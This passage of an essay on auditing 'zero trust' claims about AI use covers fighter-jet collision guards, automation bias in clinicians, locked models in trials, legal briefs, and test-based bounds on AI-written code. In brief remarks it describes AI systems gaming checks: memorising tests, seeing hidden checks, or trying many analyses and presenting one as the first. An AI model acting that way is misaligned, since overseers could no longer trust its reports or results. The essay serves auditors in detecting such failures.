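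Where the surroundings can't be simplified, they recommend several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. Shutting down is expensive, so the middle layer is worth having even if nobody can guarantee that it works. In a car, a guard that uses AI could be this middle layer, slowing down early and smoothly and leaving emergency braking to a conventional guard. They also propose specialised guards for different situations, such as motorways and dense traffic, with a simple and reliable detector to choose between them.

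### A guard in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together, and that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. One cause is pilots losing consciousness in sharp turns.

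The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves alone don't establish that figure, because a success rate also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

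Auto GCAS protects human pilots, so its record is not direct evidence about AI. But its monitor doesn't depend on who is flying, so an AI pilot could use the same protection, as long as it couldn't switch the system off or take the aircraft outside the conditions in which engineers had tested the manoeuvre.

The Air Force also had to keep the guard from interfering with normal flying. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a guard that pulled up too early would spoil their missions and give them a reason to turn it off.

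The guard uses an unusually simple model of the world, since mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance. A map isn't enough for avoiding other aircraft, because they move. Weber reports that the developers built a separate system for this, Auto ACAS, and combined it with Auto GCAS.

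## Auditing a claim of zero trust

Someone who claims their use of AI is zero trust promises that no AI, however inaccurate, can make the answer wrong more often than stated. The auditor's job is to look for an AI that would break that promise.

### The audit in order

1. Write the claim as a guarantee over every possible AI. "Our contract checker is zero trust" is too vague to audit. "Whatever the AI does, an unsigned contract has at most a 1% chance of approval" is exact enough.
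2. List everything the guarantee relies on, including people, data, software and any assumption that conditions will stay the same. If the list includes an AI's accuracy, the claim fails.
3. Replace the AI with random noise and see whether the guarantee survives.
4. Trace what data the AI could see, both in training and in use, and look for anything that reveals or influences the trusted step.
5. Count the models and analyses that people tried before they arrived at this answer.
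6. List the harms that the guarantee does not cover.

The third step is often a thought experiment, but sometimes the auditor can carry it out. For a trial, she can take an old dataset, shuffle the treatment labels so that no real effect remains, give every patient a random score and run the planned analysis. If the stated type I error rate is 5%, repeating this 1,000 times should produce about 50 false findings, and a count outside 37 to 63 would be suspicious. If forecasts replace the control group, she needs no data, because random forecasts make the estimated effect random too.

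A faulty AI can be harder to catch than one that outputs random noise. A person reviewing an AI's reports will spot gibberish at once but may miss a fluent mistake, and a program that memorised the test questions will pass a test that noise would fail. The auditor should therefore also imagine an AI whose answers are all wrong in the same plausible way, and one that has already seen whatever the trusted step will check.

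The sixth step matters because a guarantee covers only the answer. A hospital that sends patients' records to an outside company for scoring can leak them even if its trial is valid. A checker that rejects most of an AI's proposals may delay a project by months, and the user still pays for the rejected proposals.

### Twenty analyses and one finding

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher tests it in 20 independent analyses, each with a type I error rate of 5%. The chance that none gives a false positive is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

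| Independent analyses | Chance of at least one false finding | Error rate per analysis that keeps the total within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% |

Analyses of the same patients are usually not independent, which lowers the total chance of a false positive, but that chance still exceeds 5%. The error comes from reporting the one analysis that gave a positive result and leaving out the other 19.

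If the researcher names one analysis before seeing any results, that analysis has a 5% chance of a false finding, regardless of the others. She can still run the other 19 and describe them as exploratory. To be able to claim an effect from any of the 20, she can divide the 5% among them in advance, as in the last column. Yang and colleagues give a related reason to fix the assumptions in advance too: data cannot test an assumption that someone chose after looking at them.

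Trying many models causes the same problem. If 20 models each guess at random between two answers on 100 test cases, the best will typically get about 59 right, which looks like modest predictive ability. The developer can check whether the score was luck by testing that model on new cases.

The auditor needs a dated record of the plan and a log of every run, because the final report includes only what its writers kept. The log is especially important if an AI agent did the analysis, since the agent can try 20 versions in minutes and present the last as if it were the first.

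### People as the trusted step

Many claims of safe AI use depend on a person reviewing the output. The review counts as a trusted step only if there is a limit on how often the person misses an error, and that limit holds whatever the AI produces.

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

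| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate. But they show that a reviewer's accuracy can depend heavily on the AI's, which must not happen in a trusted step.

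Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not.

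Warnings help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so a hospital that relied on it would be trusting those models too.

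The order of work also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the AI's keeps hers independent, but if she does this for every case rather than a random sample, the AI saves her no work.

The auditor should also ask who decides what the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If an AI passes on only the cases it is unsure about, even a perfect reviewer cannot catch its confident mistakes.

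Review also takes time, and people have less reason to do it as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts when it could look up one line, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27/600). No people took part, but a manager can do the same calculation for human staff. Once the AI's error rate falls below the break-even point, a manager who cares only about the average time lost will cut the checks, which removes the guarantee.

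### A trial with a locked score

A drug company claims that its trial needs no trust in the AI, because the AI only supplies a prognostic score. The auditor's findings might look like this:

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | For every possible model, a drug with no effect appears to have one at most 5% of the time |
| Trusted | The lottery and its secrecy, the measurement of outcomes, the treatment of dropouts, the analysis software, and a trial large enough for the formulas |
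| Random noise | The regression gives the score almost no weight, and the type I error rate stays at 5% |
| Data the AI could see | Past patients' records and the new patients' baseline data, but nobody's treatment |
| Attempts | One model and one main analysis, both in the protocol before the trial began |
| Not covered | Low power, rare side effects, the privacy of past patients, and the cost of the model |

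This claim passes, as Jingyuan Yang also concludes for scores of this kind.

The auditor still needs evidence that the model was locked. The company can put a cryptographic fingerprint of the model in the protocol, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numbers. After the trial, the auditor calculates the fingerprint again, runs the model on the baseline data and compares every score with the one in the analysis. If the fingerprint and scores match, the auditor knows that nobody swapped the model or edited the scores, and does not have to judge whether the model is good.

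If the company also claims that the trial is certain to have 90% power with a quarter fewer patients, that claim fails at the third step, because the smaller trial would have only about 80% power if the scores were random.

### A legal brief with real citations

A law firm uses an AI to draft briefs and looks up every citation in the court's records. The firm tells clients that it does not have to trust the AI.

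The claim could be a guarantee that no AI can get an invented decision into a brief. The firm then relies on the records, the person who searches them and a rule that every citation is searched. If the AI produces random case names, nearly all of them will fail the search, and any that pass belong to real decisions, so the guarantee holds.

Clients will probably take the claim to mean that the brief states the law correctly, which isn't guaranteed. The auditor can imagine an AI whose citations would all pass even though it picked real decisions at random from the records and strung them together with arguments that don't follow.

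*From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides the errors in such drafts into two kinds. Errors of commission, such as an invented case or a false account of a ruling, are in the text, so a lawyer can check them against the record. Errors of omission are facts or decisions the brief should have included. Nothing in the brief points to them, so a lawyer can find them only by redoing the research. A New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that omit decisions binding on the court.

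AI reviewers have difficulty with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the remaining seven by deleting information.

The firm can keep the narrow guarantee and tell clients that every decision cited in the brief exists and contains the words quoted from it. It can extend the guarantee to what the courts decided by having a lawyer read each decision before seeing the AI's summary, though that relies on the lawyer's judgement. It can check for omissions by redoing the research for a random sample of its briefs. If none of 60 sampled briefs is missing a binding decision, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its briefs have this fault (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

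The firm can learn how often the fault occurs by checking a random sample of briefs. *From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because a judgement about one document does not generalise to others. That is right for a single brief, but it doesn't prevent the firm from estimating a rate across many.

### Code that passes 1,000 tests

A software company says its AI-written program is reliable because it passed 1,000 tests. If the program fails on a share p of all uses, it passes 1,000 random tests with probability (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.3%, this is about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the program fails on no more than about 0.3% of uses.

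This bound holds for any AI, so it is a genuine zero trust guarantee, but only on two conditions:

- Someone drew the tests at random from real use. Programmers usually write tests for the cases they think of, and the program may fail on the ones they overlooked.
- The AI never saw the tests or their expected results. Otherwise, it could write a program that contains the 1,000 right answers and fails on everything else.

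The tests' expected results must also be right. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, and both apply a fixed discount before tax when it should come after, the program will pass the tests but charge the wrong amount on every discounted order.

The auditor has to count the AI's attempts. Suppose the AI writes 20 programs that each fail on 0.3% of uses, and the company gives each one 1,000 fresh random tests. Each program has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Reusing the same tests is worse, because the AI can fix just the failures those tests reveal. The company should set aside 1,000 tests, leave them untouched until the program is final, and use them once.

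A failure rate of 0.3% may also be far too high. At that rate, a payment program that handles a million transfers a day could get 3,000 of them wrong. Random tests can miss rarer failures entirely. If a calendar program fails only on 29 February, which is one date in 1,461, a test of 1,000 random dates will miss the fault about half the time. A proof that the program handles every date correctly would cover that day too, provided that the specification was right.

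Random tests give even less protection against attackers, who look for the rare input that causes damage. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found security vulnerabilities, most of critical or high severity, in code from all seven of the popular language models it examined. A program can pass every test of its intended behavior and still allow actions it should prevent. The auditor therefore has to list security failures among the harms the bound doesn't cover.

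### Restating a claim as limited trust

When a claim fails the audit, its owner can often state what the AI must achieve for the answer to be good enough. A usable limited trust claim has this form:

*The result is acceptable as long as [a measure of accuracy] stays within [a range] for [these cases]. The evidence is [a test]. If the accuracy leaves the range, [someone] will notice by [a method].*

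Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and an AI decides who gets a full examination. Nobody examines the people it clears, so the programme isn't a zero trust use. If the service can accept at most 5 missed patients, the AI has to detect at least 95 of the 100.

That figure is an average, so an AI that detects exactly 95% of ill people will miss more than 5 of the 100 about 38% of the time. To miss 5 or fewer in 95 out of 100 such programmes, it has to detect about 97.4%. The service should therefore decide whether to limit the average or the result of each programme.

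It then has to show that the AI reaches the required level. The table gives three possible tests on randomly chosen ill people. An AI that detects less than 95% of ill people has at most a 5% chance of passing any given test.

| Ill people in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that an AI with 98% detection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |

The smallest test is the easiest to run, but it will usually reject even a good AI. Finding the ill people also takes a lot of work. If only 1% of the population is ill, the service has to examine about 5,900 randomly chosen people to find 59. It could use patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, but these may have more obvious symptoms, which would make the AI look better than it is.

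The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because an AI could avoid missing any ill people by flagging everyone. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people, the service has to examine 990 of them in addition to the ill people the AI flags. Finally, the service has to keep measuring the AI's accuracy, which a new scanner or a change in the population can lower. Each year, it can fully examine a random sample of the people the AI clears.

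### Model influence and decision consequence

Drug regulators have a framework for deciding how much evidence of this kind to demand. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery or internal work, such as drafting documents, that does not affect patients or the reliability of studies.

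A company first defines the question and the AI's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the model risk, which combines how much the answer depends on the AI compared with other evidence (model influence) and how serious a wrong decision would be (decision consequence). The company plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the AI is adequate for the role.

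The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The AI's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch. A wrong volume could still lead to medication errors, but the measurements make the AI's influence low, so the risk is medium.

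The FDA, like Fisher, holds that risk comes from how people use a model. A trusted step lowers the model's influence, so Jingyuan Yang rates influence as low for prognostic scores and high for AI forecasts that replace a control group. But a step can lower the model's influence and still miss its errors. Suppose 1% of the vials in a large batch are underfilled, the AI passes every vial, and the manufacturer measures 60. The sample will contain no underfilled vials about 55% of the time (0.99^60). An auditor therefore has to check the sample size as well as the influence rating.

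The FDA uses "credibility" to mean trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in a particular role. This is limited trust under a different name. For a zero trust use, the company needs such evidence only for the benefits that depend on the model.

The guidance is not binding and was apparently still a draft in November 2026, when Jingyuan Yang called it one. The FDA also calls it a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain. A final version may be listed under "AI" or "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

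In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on ten short principles, listed in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They again call for a clear context of use and testing in proportion to risk, and they add privacy, regular re-evaluation and plain information for users and patients. They contain no numerical limits, so a company still has to choose its own error rate and defend it.

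One of the agencies' principles is that companies should assess the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. A company that relies on a nurse to catch an AI's dosing errors should therefore test the nurse and the AI together, for example by planting wrong doses in a simulated ward and counting how many she stops.
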